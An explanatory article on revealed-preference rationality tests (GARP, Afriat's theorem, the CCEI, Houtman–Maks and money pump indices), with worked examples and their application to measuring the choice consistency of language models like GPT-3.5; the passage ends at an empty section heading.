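# Revealed-preference rationality indices applied to language models

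## What does it mean for a set of purchases to be consistent?

Revealed-preference rationality indices measure how closely a series of choices resembles the choices of someone with one stable goal. Economists developed them to study shoppers, by checking whether a single ranking of the alternatives could explain all of a shopper's purchases, given the prices at the time. The calculation uses only prices and quantities, so it can be applied to almost any chooser. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, cite earlier tests on children, monkeys, rats and pigeons, and ran what they describe as the first on GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT.

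The indices all measure departures from one axiom, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. It takes a few definitions to state.

### Budgets, bundles and revealed preference

A bundle is the quantities of each good that a chooser buys in one decision. If the goods are apples and pears, (20, 40) means 20 apples and 40 pears. Prices are listed in the same order, so at prices (1, 2) an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2. The cost of a bundle is the sum of each quantity times its price, so (20, 40) costs 20 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 100 at those prices. The cost of bundle x at prices p is usually written p·x.

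The budget set is all the bundles a chooser can afford at given prices and income. With two goods it is a triangle, and its sloping edge, the budget line, holds the bundles that use up the whole income. In a budget task, a person or model repeatedly divides a fixed sum between goods at stated prices. The prices change between decisions so that the budget lines cross. If two lines did not cross, one budget set would lie wholly inside the other, and a chooser who spent everything could not contradict itself across the two, because the bundle chosen from the larger budget would be unaffordable in the smaller one.

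A utility function assigns every bundle a number, with higher numbers for preferred bundles. Only the order of the numbers matters, so doubling them all, or squaring them if they are positive, leaves every choice the same. A utility function rationalises a dataset if every chosen bundle has the highest utility in its budget set or ties for the highest.

Economists once took utility to be an amount of satisfaction, which nobody could observe. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry) traces revealed preference theory to 1938, when Paul Samuelson showed that rational choice could be described from observable data alone. In this theory, a chosen bundle is revealed preferred to any other bundle that was affordable at the time. Someone who buys x when y would have cost no more shows that they like x at least as well as y. If y would have cost strictly less, the evidence is stronger, because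 the buyer could have had y and kept some money.

Take a chooser with an income of 100 who makes three purchases. At prices (1, 2) it buys (20, 40). At prices (2, 1) it buys (40, 20), and at prices (1, 1) it buys (50, 50). Here is what each of these bundles would have cost at each set of prices:

| Prices | Cost of (20, 40) | Cost of (40, 20) | Cost of (50, 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 100, bought | 80 | 150 |
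| (2, 1) | 80 | 100, bought | 150 |
| (1, 1) | 60 | 60 | 100, bought |

The inconsistency is in the top left corner. The chooser bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive. Each time it bought one of the bundles (20, 40) and (40, 20), it could have bought the other and had 20 left over. It has therefore shown a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which is impossible under any ranking.

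The purchase of (50, 50) does not conflict with the other two. That bundle is revealed preferred to both of the others, but both times the chooser bought one of them, (50, 50) cost 150, which was more than the budget.

### The weak, strong and generalized axioms

Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, or WARP, rules out this kind of pair. If x is revealed preferred to a different bundle y, then y is never revealed preferred to x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to chains with the strong axiom, or SARP. If x is revealed preferred to y, y to z, and so on, then the last bundle is never revealed preferred to x, unless all the bundles are the same.

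GARP also covers chains but is more lenient about ties. It requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, then x did not cost strictly less than y when the chooser bought y. Suppose that at prices (1, 1) somebody buys (50, 50) one day and (70, 30) the next. Each bundle was affordable when they bought the other, so the purchases violate both WARP and SARP. But neither bundle was strictly cheaper than the other, so they satisfy GARP, and a person who regards apples and pears as interchangeable could reasonably make both purchases. WARP and SARP in effect assume that each budget has one best bundle, and there is no reason to require that of a chooser.

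Equivalently, data satisfy GARP if they contain no violation cycle, which is a chain of revealed preferences that returns to its start with at least one strict step. In the running example, (20, 40) and (40, 20) form a violation cycle in which both steps are strict.

Why bother with chains, if comparing purchases two at a time already catches a case like that? Because with three goods it can miss one. Add plums, keep the income at 100, and consider these purchases:

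- at prices (1, 2, 3), the bundle (25, 0, 25)
- at prices (3, 1, 2), the bundle (25, 25, 0)
- at prices (2, 3, 1), the bundle (0, 25, 25)

At each set of prices, the next bundle on the list (or the first, after the last) would have cost 75 and the remaining one 125. Between any two purchases, the preference runs in only one direction, so WARP holds. But the three preferences form a cycle, in which (25, 0, 25) is preferred to (25, 25, 0), which is preferred to (0, 25, 25), which is preferred to (25, 0, 25). Each preference is strict, so no utility function can produce these purchases, and only a test that follows chains of preferences can detect this.

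With two goods this cannot happen. Rose proved in 1958 that WARP implies SARP when there are only two goods, and Gale gave a counterexample for more than two goods in 1960, according to *Transitivity of preferences* by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock. For GARP too, the pairwise version is equivalent to the full axiom when there are two goods. The shortcut in Banerjee and Murphy's *A simplified test for preference rationality of two-commodity choice*, first published in 2006, relies on this equivalence. Cherchye and colleagues also found the exact condition on budgets under which chains add nothing to WARP. For any three lists of prices, each divided by income, some weighted average of two of them has to be at least as high as the third for every good, or at most as high for every good. Any three budgets with two goods meet this condition, but the three plum budgets do not.

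Language-model experiments that use only two goods do not test the longer chains. Chen and colleagues gave GPT two commodities at a time, and they note that WARP and SARP are equivalent in their setting. A model whose choices among three kinds of fruit would form a cycle can still pass such a test.

### Afriat's theorem

A consistent ranking of the bundles somebody happened to buy is still a good deal less than a utility function over every bundle they might have bought. Samuelson and Houthakker had assumed that the observer knows the chooser's whole demand function, that is, what they would buy at every possible price. Sydney Afriat took up the realistic case, a finite list of purchases, in 1967. Erwin Diewert in 1973 and Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, made the argument more transparent and gave complete proofs, and Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in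 *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, credit Varian with the name GARP. (Afriat had called the condition cyclical consistency.)

Suppose that there are n purchases, and that at prices p_t the chooser bought bundle x_t. By Afriat's theorem, the following three conditions are equivalent:

1. The data satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers u_t and λ_t, one of each per purchase and every λ_t above zero, such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t) for every pair of purchases s and t. These are the Afriat inequalities.
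3. A continuous, monotone and concave utility function rationalises the data.

A utility function is continuous if it has no sudden jumps, and monotone if more is better. Concave roughly means diminishing returns, meaning that a mixture of two bundles has at least the average of their utilities, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture.

Showing that a utility maximiser satisfies GARP is the easy part. Each bundle in a chain has at least as much utility as the next, so the first bundle, x, has at least as much as the last, y. If x had cost strictly less than y when the chooser bought y, the chooser could have afforded a bundle slightly better than x. That bundle would also have been better than y, so a utility maximiser would not have bought y.

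The argument needs one assumption, local non-satiation, which means that near any bundle there is another that the chooser likes more. Without it, any set of purchases would be consistent with maximising utility, because a chooser who is indifferent between all bundles maximises a constant utility function whatever it buys.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret u_t in the Afriat inequalities as the utility of bundle x_t and λ_t as the marginal utility of income, the extra utility from one more unit of money. A concave utility function never rises above its tangent, so the utility of another bundle x_s is at most u_t plus the slope at x_t times the change from x_t to x_s. If the chooser has spent the budget to maximize utility, the slope in the direction of each good is λ_t times its price. Substituting these slopes into the bound gives the Afriat inequalities.

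*Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) shows in a few lines how to construct a utility function from the inequalities. Each purchase t defines an expression, u_t + λ_t (p_t·x − p_t·x_t), that assigns a number to every bundle x. The utility of x is the smallest of these n numbers. Each expression is a plane that slopes upward in every good, and the minimum of such planes is continuous, monotone and concave. At a purchased bundle x_t, plane t gives exactly u_t, and by the inequalities no other plane gives less, so the utility of x_t is u_t. Any bundle that was affordable when x_t was bought cost no more than x_t, so plane t gives it at most u_t. Its utility is the minimum over all the planes and so is also at most u_t, which means that no bundle in the budget set has higher utility than x_t.

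The hard step is to show that GARP guarantees a solution to the inequalities. Fostel and colleagues begin with the case in which no other purchased bundle ever costs exactly what the chooser spent. Then there must be some purchase at whose prices every other purchased bundle was too expensive. Otherwise, each purchase could be followed by another that was cheaper at its prices, and because the list is finite, this sequence would eventually repeat a purchase and form a cycle that violates GARP. The proof sets that purchase aside, solves the inequalities for the rest in the same way, then adds it back with a low enough u and a large enough λ. This method fails when there are exact ties, because no λ can make up for a cost difference of zero. Afriat's original proof had trouble with the same case, which Fostel and colleagues handle with two new arguments, one by induction and one by linear programming.

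The recipe works on the running example once the purchase of (40, 20) is out of the way. Give (50, 50) a utility of 40 and a λ of 1. The bundle (20, 40) cost 60 at prices (1, 1), which is 40 less than the chooser spent, so its utility can be at most 40 − 40 = 0. Set it to 0. Going the other way, (50, 50) cost 50 too much at prices (1, 2), so λ for that purchase has to satisfy 40 ≤ 0 + 50λ, and λ = 1 will do. For a apples and b pears, the utility is then the smaller of

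a + 2b − 100 and a + b − 60.

This describes a chooser for whom a pear is worth two apples up to the fortieth pear, and one apple after that. It is a perfectly sensible taste, and both purchases maximise it. (Many other utility functions would fit the two purchases equally well.)

If we put (40, 20) back and number the purchases at prices (1, 2) and (2, 1) as 1 and 2, the inequalities include u_2 ≤ u_1 − 20λ_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2 − 20λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −20(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

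### What the data cannot refute

No finite set of purchases from ordinary budgets can show that a chooser's utility is not concave. If the choices maximise any locally non-satiated utility function, they satisfy GARP, and by the theorem some concave function also fits them, as in condition 3. This is true even if the chooser hates mixing and wants all apples or all pears. The same goes for continuity and monotonicity.

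Suppose a chooser's utility from a apples and b pears is a² + b², which penalises mixtures. With an income of 100, it buys 100 apples at prices (1, 2), 100 pears at prices (2, 1), and 100 of one or the other at prices (1, 1). These purchases would also maximise a + b, a utility that depends only on the total number of fruit. The chooser never buys a mixture on a straight budget line, so its purchases contain no evidence of how much it dislikes mixtures.

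The result depends on the budget line being straight. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that with curved budgets a close relative of concavity becomes testable. It also matters that the chooser can pick any point on the line. When Harbaugh and colleagues tested schoolchildren in 2001, they offered short menus of potato chips and fruit juice, because many of the children could not do the arithmetic of a budget. Suppose a child picks x from a menu that also offers a bundle with more food than y, and picks y from a menu that also offers a bundle with more food than x. Her choices contradict each other only if she wants the extra food. Local non-satiation guarantees that a slightly better bundle exists, but that bundle may not be on the menu. Harbaugh and colleagues therefore had to assume that more of a good always makes a bundle strictly better.

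### How to check a dataset

Checking possible violation cycles one by one is impractical because their number grows exponentially with the number of purchases. Varian's method avoids this in three steps.

We can represent a set of purchases as a graph. Each purchase is a point, and an arrow runs from t to s if bundle s was affordable when the chooser bought bundle t. In the running example, (20, 40) and (40, 20) point to each other, and (50, 50) points to both.

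The next step is to compute the transitive closure, which adds an arrow from t to s wherever one can get from t to s through intermediate points. Warshall's algorithm takes each point k in turn and, for every pair t and s, adds an arrow from t to s if there are already arrows from t to k and from k to s. These three nested loops over n purchases take n³ steps. For 25 purchases that is 15,625 steps, which a computer finishes in far less than a second. In the running example, the closure adds no new link between different bundles.

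The last step is to check every arrow from t to s for a strict reversal, which occurs if bundle t cost strictly less than bundle s when the chooser bought s. The arrow from (20, 40) to (40, 20) fails, because (20, 40) cost 80 at prices (2, 1) and the chooser spent 100. The arrow in the opposite direction fails for the same reason. The two arrows from (50, 50) pass, because that bundle cost 150 on both other occasions.

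A linear-programming solver can also be used to check whether the Afriat inequalities have a solution. With n purchases there are about n² inequalities in 2n unknowns, so a set of 25 gives about 600 inequalities in 50 unknowns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes both methods. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Krishnamurthy's agents are radars, and the test applies to them in the same way as to shoppers.

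Krishnamurthy also uses the axiom to predict choices, by requiring a future choice to be consistent with the past ones. Suppose the chooser in the running example has so far bought only (20, 40) and (50, 50), and now faces prices (2, 1). Any bundle on the new budget line is revealed preferred to (20, 40), which would have cost only 80. To satisfy GARP, the new bundle must therefore have been unaffordable when the chooser bought (20, 40) at prices (1, 2), which means it must contain fewer than 33⅓ apples. The chooser can buy at most 50 apples, so about two thirds of the budget line satisfies GARP. The chooser actually bought 40 apples, which violates it.

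The check is pass or fail, so it doesn't distinguish a chooser that wastes a penny from one that wastes a fifth of its income. Economists therefore measure how severe a failure is with indices such as Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI).

The check also ignores the order of the purchases. It assumes that they all reflect a single, unchanging set of tastes, so a failure can mean that tastes changed between purchases. Harbaugh and colleagues describe a way around this for human subjects. The experimenter collects all the choices in one sitting, which leaves little time for tastes to change, and then carries out one of them at random, so any choice could have real consequences.

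### How a language model makes a purchase

A language model takes in and produces text, so the experimenter has to put the budget task into words. In the prompt, the experimenter states the sum to divide and the prices, and asks for an allocation. A program then picks out the quantities in the reply and records them as a bundle. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo to act as a human decision maker and to choose the solutions it liked most. They explained the format, then gave it 25 tasks, each with 100 points to divide between two commodities at randomly generated prices.

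A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of each next word is. At 0, the same prompt gives much the same reply every time, and at higher values the replies vary more. Chen and colleagues ran their main experiment at 0 and repeated it at 0.5 and 1.

The experimenter also has to decide which replies to treat as coming from one chooser. Prompts can cast the same model as an economist in one conversation and a child in the next, and there is no obvious reason to expect both roles to have the same preferences over fruit. Andrews (2026) suggests in *Revealed Rationality* fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that batch.

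The standard calculation treats the amount spent on each purchase as the chooser's income, so a reply that uses only 90 of the 100 available points counts as a choice from a budget of 90. A model that left half its points unspent every time could therefore still satisfy GARP.

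## How does Afriat's index measure the size of an inconsistency?

Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, measures how much one has to discount the evidence in a set of purchases before the contradictions disappear. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is best. Afriat applied it to consumers in 1973, six years after his theorem, and economists still use it more than any other index. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, attribute this mainly to how easy it is to calculate.

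Some purchases are stronger evidence of a preference than others. Someone who spends 100 on x when y would have cost 50 has given up a lot to get x. If y would have cost 99, a small slip could explain the purchase. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, motivates the index in this way. Pick a number e between 0 and 1, and count x_t as revealed preferred to x_s only if x_s would have cost at most e times what the chooser spent:

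p_t·x_s ≤ e × (p_t·x_t).

The preference is strict if the left side is smaller. The data satisfy e-GARP if no chain of these preferences returns to its start with at least one strict step. At e = 1 this is ordinary GARP. Lowering e can only remove comparisons. At e = 0 none are left, so every dataset satisfies e-GARP. The CCEI is the largest e at which the data satisfy it.

In the running example, the chooser spent 100 on each of (20, 40) and (40, 20) when the other would have cost 80. For any e above 0.80, both preferences are strict and contradict each other. At exactly 0.80, both are ties, so the cycle has no strict step and the data pass. The CCEI is therefore 0.80. Buying (50, 50) does not affect it because that bundle is not in any cycle. In the example with plums, every step of the three-way cycle has a cost ratio of 75 to 100, so the CCEI is 0.75.

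Afriat's theorem has a version for each e, in which the data satisfy e-GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing utility function ranks every chosen bundle at least as high as any bundle that would have cost at most e times the amount spent. The Afriat inequalities become u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t (p_t·x_s − e p_t·x_t). At e = 0.80, the two inequalities that had no joint solution in the running example reduce to u_2 ≤ u_1 and u_1 ≤ u_2, which both hold when the two bundles have equal utility.

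A computer can find the index by binary search, because data that pass the GARP check at one level of e also pass at every lower level. The running example passes at e = 0.5 and then at 0.75, but fails at 0.875 and then at 0.8125. After these four checks, the index must lie between 0.75 and 0.8125. Each further check halves the gap, so ten checks in all determine the index to within a thousandth.

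The index can also be found exactly, because the result of the check can change only where e equals the ratio of some bundle's cost to the amount spent. With 25 purchases there are 25 × 24 = 600 such ratios, and a binary search of the sorted list takes about ten checks. In *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues gave an exact algorithm that stays fast on large datasets, and they knew of no earlier one.

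### The weakest link

Suppose that at prices (2, 1) the chooser buys (34, 32) instead of (40, 20), which also uses the full budget of 100. At prices (1, 2) the new bundle would have cost 98, so the chooser passed up a saving of only 2 by buying (20, 40). At prices (2, 1), (20, 40) would still have cost 80, a saving of 20. Yet the CCEI rises from 0.80 to 0.98.

At any e below 0.98, the preference for (20, 40) over (34, 32) no longer counts, which breaks the cycle, so the data pass. At exactly 0.98, that preference is a tie while the other is still strict, so the data fail. Because no largest e passes, the formal definition uses the supremum, the number that the passing values approach from below, which is 0.98 here.

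The CCEI can also be calculated from the violation cycles. The weakest step in each cycle has the largest cost ratio, and the index is the smallest of these ratios across all the cycles. A large inconsistency in one step can therefore have almost no effect on the score if another step in the same cycle has a small one.

The CCEI assumes the ranking that implies the least waste, because we do not know which of the chooser's two choices, (20, 40) or (34, 32), was the mistake. If the chooser slightly prefers (34, 32), it made one mistake, at prices (1, 2), and wasted about 2. If it prefers (20, 40), it wasted at least 20 at prices (2, 1).

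One bad cycle can lower the score of a whole dataset, no matter how consistent the other purchases are, although one small step within a cycle can raise that cycle's score. In the master's thesis *Extent of Irrationality of the Consumer*, Opatrný (2017) removed each subject's worst choice from an experimental dataset and found that consistency rose by 6 percentage points.

### An index for each purchase

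Varian objected that the CCEI is one number for the whole dataset, so it gives little idea of which purchases cause the inconsistency. He proposed a separate efficiency number for each purchase, much as a regression has a residual for each observation.

For each purchase, the calculation first finds the cheapest bundle revealed preferred to the one bought and divides its cost by the amount spent. With (34, 32) in the running example, this gives 0.98 for the purchase at prices (1, 2), 0.80 for the one at (2, 1) and 1 for the one at (1, 1). These figures overstate the problem, because reducing one budget in a cycle is often enough to break it. Varian's algorithm therefore reduces only the budget with the highest figure below 1, checks the data again, and repeats until no cycle remains. Here it can stop after reducing the budget at prices (1, 2) by slightly over 2%.

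Varian applied this to data from 38 long-term patients at a state hospital in New York, who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, milk and admission to dances. Over seven weeks, the experimenters halved and doubled the prices of various goods. Nine patients violated GARP. The algorithm reduced 14 of their weekly budgets, 12 of them by no more than 7%. The patient with the lowest CCEI, 0.81, needed a 19% reduction in one week, a 1% reduction in another and none in the other five. The CCEI alone does not distinguish this patient from someone who wasted a fifth of the budget every week.

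To get a single score from these numbers, a researcher can average the adjustments or add up their squares. Using the smallest number instead gives the CCEI. In the original running example, reducing one budget by 20% breaks the cycle, so the average adjustment over the three purchases is 6.7%. If the same pair of purchases were the only inconsistency among 25 purchases, the average would be 0.8%, but the CCEI would still be 0.80.

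The drawback is that the smallest total adjustment is hard to compute. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large dataset. Varian's own procedure is a quick approximation that can adjust the budgets more than necessary.

### When a perfect score hides a violation

Moving the second bundle further along its budget line exposes a defect in the CCEI. The other bundle stays at (20, 40) in every row, and would have cost 80 at prices (2, 1).

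| Bought at prices (2, 1) | Its cost at prices (1, 2) | GARP | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 20) | 80 | fails | 0.80 |
| (34, 32) | 98 | fails | 0.98 |
| (33⅓, 33⅓) | 100 | fails | 1 |
| (33, 34) | 101 | holds | 1 |

The bundle (33⅓, 33⅓) lies where the two budget lines cross, so it cost the full budget of 100 when the chooser bought (20, 40). When the chooser bought (33⅓, 33⅓), (20, 40) cost only 80. These choices form a violation cycle with one strict step. But any e below 1 removes the tie and breaks the cycle, so the supremum is 1.

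Murphy and Banerjee (2014), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, call such a case a cost efficient violation. In three of the four experimental studies they reviewed, most of the violations were of this kind. Counting every subject with a CCEI of 1 as rational will therefore sometimes overstate the number of rational subjects.

Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024) proved in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* that redefining the index to remove this problem would create another, because no index can be both continuous (small changes in the data have small effects on the score) and accurate (only data satisfying GARP score 1). Suppose the bundle moves along its budget line from (33, 34) towards (33⅓, 33⅓). The data satisfy GARP at every point before (33⅓, 33⅓), so they must score 1. A continuous index must then also give a score of 1 at (33⅓, 33⅓), where the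 data violate GARP, so it can't be accurate. The CCEI is continuous, whereas the Houtman–Maks and money pump indices detect every violation but can jump when a bundle moves slightly.

Chen, Lanier and Quah also showed that the inaccuracy is limited, because if the CCEI is 1, an arbitrarily small change to the purchases would make them satisfy GARP. But whatever its utility function, the chooser could still have done at least as well for less money on some occasion. This loss may be tiny, though such losses would add up if the chooser repeated the purchases. The index also gives the same perfect score to a dataset with one cycle of this kind as to one with twenty.

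Experimenters can avoid ties by choosing prices at random. Andrews proves that, with probability one, the CCEI equals 1 if and only if the data satisfy GARP, provided that:

- the experimenter draws the prices for each task independently from continuous distributions
- income is fixed, or drawn independently of the prices
- each choice depends only on the prices and income in its own task
- the chooser spends the whole budget.

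With two goods, the prices at which a bundle from one task costs exactly 100 form a line in the plane of possible prices, and the randomly drawn prices of another task have zero probability of landing on that line. There are finitely many pairs of tasks, so with probability one no bundle costs exactly 100 at another task's prices. Every step of a violation cycle is then strict, which puts the cycle's largest cost ratio, and therefore the CCEI, below 1.

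The third condition, that the bundle from one task is unrelated to the prices in the other, can fail if a language model sees both tasks in one conversation. The model could then choose the point where the two budget lines cross, which would make ties possible again. Starting a new conversation for each task prevents this. Rounding can also break the conditions, since whole-number prices do not come from a continuous distribution, and a model that answers in whole units may leave part of its budget unspent. Chen and colleagues generated their prices for GPT-3.5 randomly, so ties are probably less of a concern there than in experiments with a short list of round prices.

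### Is it wasted money?

Varian describes the CCEI as allowing a consumer to "waste" a fraction 1 − e of income on each purchase. This is the usual interpretation, and it fits the original running example well. If the chooser likes (20, 40) and (40, 20) equally, it could have bought an equally good bundle for 80 each time, so it wasted 20% of its money.

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that the index is hard to interpret and that reading it as a measure of waste is questionable. One difficulty is that a chooser can sometimes save more by swapping its bundles than the index suggests it wastes. A chooser that buys (20, 40) at prices (1, 2) and (34, 32) at prices (2, 1) spends 200 and has a CCEI of 0.98, which suggests a waste of 2%. If it had bought each bundle at the other's prices, it would have spent 98 + 80 = 178 on the same fruit, a saving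 of 11%. The gap is wider for a chooser that buys (0, 50) at prices (1, 2) and (40, 20) at prices (2, 1). Its CCEI is 0.80, but swapping the bundles would save it 35%.

Polisson and Quah defend the index by stating more exactly what it measures. If the CCEI is 0.9, then under some well-behaved (continuous and increasing) utility function, the chooser could never have saved materially more than 10% on a purchase and still reached the same utility. Under every well-behaved function, it could have saved nearly 10% on at least one purchase. So 1 − CCEI is a lower bound on the waste on the chooser's worst purchase, not an estimate of the total waste.

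They answer that a rational chooser need not make such swaps. Suppose somebody buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). These purchases satisfy GARP, but swapping the bundles would cut the total cost from 10 to 8. The expensive purchase might have been for a holiday, when the shopper wanted more food even though it cost more. The CCEI holds fixed the utility reached on each occasion and tests only whether the shopper could have reached it for less at that day's prices.

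This seems right for budget tasks, where each task comes with its own points and the chooser can't carry savings from one to the next. Polisson and Quah describe the waste in such tasks in terms of a smaller budget. If a subject's CCEI is 0.9, then for any well-behaved utility function the subject might have, there is some round in which the experimenter could have cut the budget by almost 10% and the subject could still have done just as well.

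The index can also be read as a measure of how well the chooser tells bundles apart, rather than how much money it wastes. *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index* (Dziewulski, 2018) starts from a finding in psychology that people can tell two stimuli apart only if the ratio of their intensities is large enough. In the paper's model, the chooser has stable tastes but may fail to notice that one bundle is better than another. It always notices the improvement if a bundle is scaled up by a large enough factor, and the smallest such factor that accounts for the purchases is the inverse of the CCEI. A score of 0.80 corresponds to a factor of 1.25, so this chooser would always notice that a bundle with 25% more of everything is better. Nobody can work out from the score alone whether the chooser was careless with money or couldn't tell similar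 bundles apart.

Neither defence addresses Echenique's other objection, that a chooser with less stable preferences can get a higher CCEI. In the running example, the chooser spent 20 on apples at prices (1, 2) and 80 on apples at prices (2, 1), perhaps because its tastes changed in between. A chooser whose tastes change completely, from wanting only apples to wanting only pears, buys (100, 0) and then (0, 100). Each bundle would have cost 200 on the other occasion, so there is no violation and its CCEI is 1. This is because it happened to want each fruit when that fruit was cheap. If its tastes had changed in the opposite direction, it would have bought (0, 50) and then (50, 0), for a CCEI of 0.50.

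The score also depends on how far the prices move. If the prices had been (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1), the chooser with the badly timed moods would have scored 0.91 instead of 0.50, even though it still spent everything on the more expensive fruit both times. Polisson and Quah's interpretation holds in these cases, because it concerns only how well a single utility function can fit the purchases. But the cases are a reason against the now common practice of using the CCEI to rank choosers by how rational they are, especially when the scores come from experiments with different budgets.

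Echenique also points out that the CCEI can disagree with other plausible measures of irrational behaviour, which is a reason to report several indices. Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5, using the CCEI as their main score and the Houtman–Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices as checks.

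## What do the Houtman–Maks and money pump indices add?

A chooser with one bad cycle among 25 purchases can have the same CCEI as a chooser with ten equally bad cycles. The Houtman–Maks index (HMI), proposed in 1985, separates the two by counting purchases instead of measuring money. It is the largest share of the choices that is jointly consistent with GARP, so a score of 1 means every choice is consistent.

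In the running example, only (20, 40) and (40, 20) contradict each other, so dropping either one leaves two consistent purchases out of three, and the HMI is 2/3. It is still 2/3 if the chooser buys (34, 32) instead of (40, 20), although that change raises the CCEI from 0.80 to 0.98. The HMI does not depend on the size of a violation, so two purchases that clash by a penny lower it as much as two that clash by half the budget. Like the CCEI, it does not identify which purchase was the mistake.

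Smeulders (2015), in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*, treats the HMI, the CCEI and Varian's index as one family of indices that give each purchase an efficiency score. The score is the same for every purchase in the CCEI, can differ between purchases in Varian's index, and must be either 0 or 1 in the HMI. A purchase with a score of 0 is no longer revealed preferred to anything, so no cycle can pass through it. This has the same effect as deleting the purchase.

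Some authors report the number of purchases to drop instead of the share to keep. PrefGraph's *Budgets*, a documentation page for a software package that runs these tests, defines the index this way. A score of 0 is then best, and a score of 1 means that one purchase must be dropped.

### Finding the largest consistent set

The HMI can be computed by trying every subset of the purchases, but the number of subsets grows from about 34 million for 25 purchases to about 10¹⁵ for 50. Cherchye and colleagues proved that computing the HMI is NP-hard by showing that a fast method would also solve the independent set problem, which is to find the largest group of points in a network with no two directly linked.

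To translate a network into purchases, each point is assigned its own good, and the chooser buys one unit of each good on a separate occasion at a price of 1. On that occasion, the goods of linked points cost almost nothing and the goods of all other points cost 2. Two purchases then contradict each other exactly when their points are linked, so the largest consistent set of purchases corresponds to the largest independent set. By the same argument, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the true HMI unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

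This result concerns the worst case, and the translation uses as many goods as purchases, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard with two goods. In *Computing Revealed Preference Goodness of fit Measures with Integer Programming*, Demuynck and Rehbeck (2021) wrote the HMI as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, such as 1 for a purchase that is kept and 0 for one that is dropped. Standard solvers handle such problems well, and on the experimental datasets they tried, every calculation took less than three seconds. For a budget task of 25 rounds, the hardness of the HMI therefore matters little in practice.

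### The trader and the fruit

The money pump index, or MPI, measures how much a trader could in principle extract from a violation cycle, as a share of what the chooser spent. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, define it for one cycle at a time. At each step, the saving is what the chooser spent minus what the next bundle in the cycle would have cost. The MPI is the sum of the savings divided by the sum of the spending:

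MPI = Σ (p_t·x_t − p_t·x_{t+1}) / Σ p_t·x_t,

where the bundle after the last one is the first one again. A score of 0 is best.

In the running example, the savings are 20 and 20 and the chooser spent 200 in the cycle, so the MPI is 40/200 = 0.20. With (34, 32) in place of (40, 20), the savings are 2 and 20, and the MPI is 22/200 = 0.11. The chooser could have saved 11% of the 200 by buying each bundle at the other's prices.

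Suppose a trader knows the chooser's habits and starts with a basket of 20 apples and 40 pears. When prices are (1, 2), the trader sells the chooser this basket for 100 and buys (40, 20) on the market for 80. When prices change to (2, 1), the trader sells the chooser (40, 20) for 100 and buys (20, 40) for 80. The trader now has the original basket back, plus 40 in cash.

In this version the chooser pays no more than it would have paid on the market, so the trader only collects savings that the chooser passed up. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, instead describes the trader as selling upgrades, and the chooser loses money. At prices (1, 2) the chooser gave up a saving of 20 to have (20, 40) rather than (40, 20), so if it already held (40, 20), it should be willing to pay 20 to exchange it for (20, 40). At prices (2, 1) it should be willing to pay 20 to change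 back. After both trades it has the basket it started with and 40 less in cash.

This story assumes a lot about the chooser's willingness to trade. In a budget task, points left over at the end of a round are worthless, so choosing the more expensive bundle doesn't show that the chooser would pay cash for it. The trader would have to take payment in fruit. This can work, because at prices (1, 2) the chooser took (20, 40) when it could have had (40, 30), so it should give up (40, 20) plus ten pears in exchange for (20, 40). The chooser also has to keep choosing the same way until the trader returns, and judge each exchange separately. A chooser who notices that it is about to buy back the basket it just sold can refuse. A language model that gets every task in a new conversation can't refuse on these grounds, because it has no record of the earlier trades.

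Echenique and colleagues call the trader a fictional character and take no position on whether real traders drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. So the MPI is best read as a measure of the size of a contradiction, not a forecast of losses.

The index also leaves out some profitable trades. The holiday shopper from the discussion of the CCEI satisfies GARP, yet a trader who takes the other side loses 2 on one purchase and gains 4 on the other. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) explain in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* that GARP rules out only pumps in which the trader never loses on any step, which are also the only pumps the MPI counts.

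### Sum or weakest link

If there is only one cycle, 1 − CCEI is the smallest percentage saving at any step, and the MPI is the average percentage saving, weighted by spending. The MPI is therefore at least as large as 1 − CCEI, and the two are equal if every step saves the same percentage, as in the original running example (0.20) and the three-way cycle with plums (0.25).

The CCEI and the MPI can differ widely. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases in which two steps are exact ties and the third saves nearly everything the chooser spent on that purchase. The ties make the CCEI equal to 1. If the third purchase also accounts for nearly all the spending in the cycle, the MPI is close to 1, the worst possible score. Longer cycles have more steps, so there are more chances for one of them to save little, and in the supermarket data that Echenique and colleagues studied,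 the two indices diverged as cycles got longer.

### One number from many cycles

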